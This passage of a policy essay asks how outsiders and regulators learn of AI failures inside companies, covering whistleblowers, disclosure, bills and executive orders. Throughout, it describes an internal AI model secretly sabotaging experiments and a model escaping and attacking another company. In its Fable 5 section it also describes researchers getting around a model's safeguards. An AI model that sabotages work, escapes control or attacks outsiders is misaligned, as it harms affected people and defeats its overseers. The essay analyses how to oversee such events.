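If an employee speaks out, reporters have a story and a company to name, campaign groups have an example, and a committee has a witness and knows which records to demand. A hearing becomes possible again, though people would probably argue about the cause for a long time because the company holds the logs. Jacob Coxon's resignation helped to start Senate talks even though he described no particular failure. But relying on employees is risky. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a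 regulator and accept a risk to their careers even when the law protects them. They read California's protections as covering employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include the engineer who noticed that the experiments didn't repeat.

**If a regulator gets a confidential report,** it learns of the incident and may look for the cause, but there is still no news coverage and groups do not mobilise. What the regulator can do next depends on the powers it already has, and California's emergency office could not order the company to change anything. The regulator would also be relying on the company's version of events. Kwon and Casper found that neither California nor New York has an independent way to check whether a developer's reports are accurate.

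**The company publishes an account.** The public and officials learn of the sabotage at the same time, which makes every later step possible. But the company has had weeks to prepare. It can choose when to publish, leave out awkward details and present the episode as a success for its monitoring, which would be partly true. It can also put the account where few people will read it, as Anthropic did with the escape of Claude Mythos Preview.

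**An outsider is harmed.** Suppose some of the altered code reached a product and wiped a hospital's patient records. The hospital would have evidence and a reason to call the police or the press. It might not know that an AI model was responsible, just as Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. Once somebody traced the damage to the model, all the steps before the vote could happen.

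Even then, the vote would be difficult. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Some bills that followed the breach were also modest. The Stop Rogue AI Act, for example, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines and best practices for securing AI agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

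### Why internal use gives outsiders so little to go on

When a company releases a model, customers report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

Internal models may also be more likely to cause serious trouble. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. They may let a model read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. An internal model can change from day to day, because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company considers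 each change too small to report, officials may hear nothing until the next quarterly summary.

Legal powers to demand information do not fully solve this. Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model leaves the developer's custody. New York makes large developers register with the state, from which officials can learn which companies to watch but not which models those companies run internally.

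Internal use of a model can give off signals, so Kwon and Casper go slightly too far in saying that it gives off none. OpenAI's prototype, an internal model, gave off a very strong signal when it broke into Hugging Face, but that happened because the model got out. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Sabotage that stays on a company's servers leaves no such trace for outsiders to detect.

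Officials in other industries get information earlier, through inspectors at nuclear plants and the FDA's control over drug trials. Legislators do not always wait for a disaster to grant such access. Congress authorised the nuclear inspectors before Three Mile Island, but people already knew where the reactors were and that they could be dangerous.

### Whether a visible warning would be enough

Some people who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI argue that a warning shot may never draw an adequate response, however visible it is. To draw one, the event has to happen while there is still time to act, surprise people, lead them to blame AI, and turn them against further AI development. Many plausible events would fail at least one of these tests. Investigators might never establish that an AI had helped someone design a virus. Cyberattacks might worsen too gradually to cause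 sudden alarm. And a government that did blame AI for an attack might respond by buying more AI to defend itself.

How convincing this is depends on what counts as adequate. Almost any law will look like a failure to someone who wants a worldwide halt. If the standard is what the older cases led to, which was inspections, reporting duties and controls on testing, it is too early to judge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which would override stronger state laws. They consider a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and would let a federal agency make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

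Evaluators inside the company might well have caught the sabotage. However, no chamber has voted on the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even a strong law may come too late.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

A more hopeful reply is that a model's abilities can move a government to act before any disaster happens. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave the model only to selected organisations. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims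 Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traced Bessent's concern partly to warnings about the systems banks use to send money.

Stronger measures then seemed possible. Hassett suggested licensing AI models the way the FDA approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described plans for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments would use. One of its sources said this work had begun before Mythos was released, so the model may have sped up an existing plan.

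The White House planned to issue an executive order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute, after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers had doubts. Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of it is about strengthening cyber defences, partly with AI tools, as the pessimists would have predicted. It also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. A leaked draft had set the limit at 90 days. The order states that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing. CSIS concluded that Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach.

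The response to Mythos, though mild, therefore shows that officials can act on a danger before it causes a disaster. But that response depended on Anthropic's decision to announce what the model could do. If the company had kept Mythos for its own research and told nobody, Bessent would have had no reason to warn the banks. Anthropic also decided who could use the model. In mid-April the Treasury and other agencies were still hoping to get access, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The Federal Reserve went without access for at least three months after helping to warn the banks, as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported.

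The June order would probably not reveal the sabotage. Its tests measure a model's hacking ability, and the 30 days of access come before a planned release, which a purely internal model does not have. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still in development but does not have to.

### Private information and voluntary disclosure

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration acted much more forcefully in response to private information. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June and then told Bessent. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos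 5 without its approval. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to DW.

Officials acted without a victim, a hearing or a public outcry, and they did not depend on Anthropic to tell them about the flaw. But Amazon could find it only because Anthropic had released the model, and no outside company could have run such a test on the model in the sabotage case. An investor or business partner might hear about an internal failure in some other way and report it. A financial stake does not necessarily stop a company from reporting, since Amazon told the government after investing at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

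Secrecy also left outsiders with too little information to tell whether Anthropic or the government was right about the decision. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company believed the flaw was narrow and that people could get similar results from other public models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was on "very shaky legal ground" in using export controls this way.

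Developers also sometimes publish their own failures, as OpenAI did with the GitHub post and Anthropic with its three attacks, and they deserve some credit for this. But much of this openness began with an outside victim, because OpenAI's admission and Anthropic's search both came after Hugging Face had gone public. The Mythos escape is a better example of unprompted disclosure, but a company that reports one failure voluntarily is free to keep quiet about the next.

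### What a regulator could do without publicity

A regulator with staff inside the company, access to the logs and the power to stop a model could deal with much of the sabotage in private. It could find the cause, order the company to fix it and warn other developers to look for the same behaviour. Engineers might speak more freely if they did not expect newspapers to quote them. The nuclear industry's institute already works roughly this way.

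Outside auditors could do part of this job. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors might find the sabotage if they can search internal records, but probably not if they see only the documents the company selects.

A regulator cannot give itself new powers or a bigger budget, though, and it cannot rally voters or campaign groups over a problem it is keeping secret. Members of Congress could hear about the sabotage in a closed briefing, as the intelligence committees do with secret programmes, and might add a clause to a bill already on its way through Congress. A contested bill would be much harder to pass, because its supporters could not tell voters, or most of their colleagues, why it was needed.

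Publicity is also a check on the regulator, because outsiders can challenge a regulator's mistakes only if they know about them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about Davis-Besse and did too little, while the Commerce Department may have done too much about Fable 5.

A regulator can sometimes create the publicity itself, as OSHA did with its press releases. An AI regulator with the same freedom could fix the immediate danger in private and then name the company, whether or not the company agreed.
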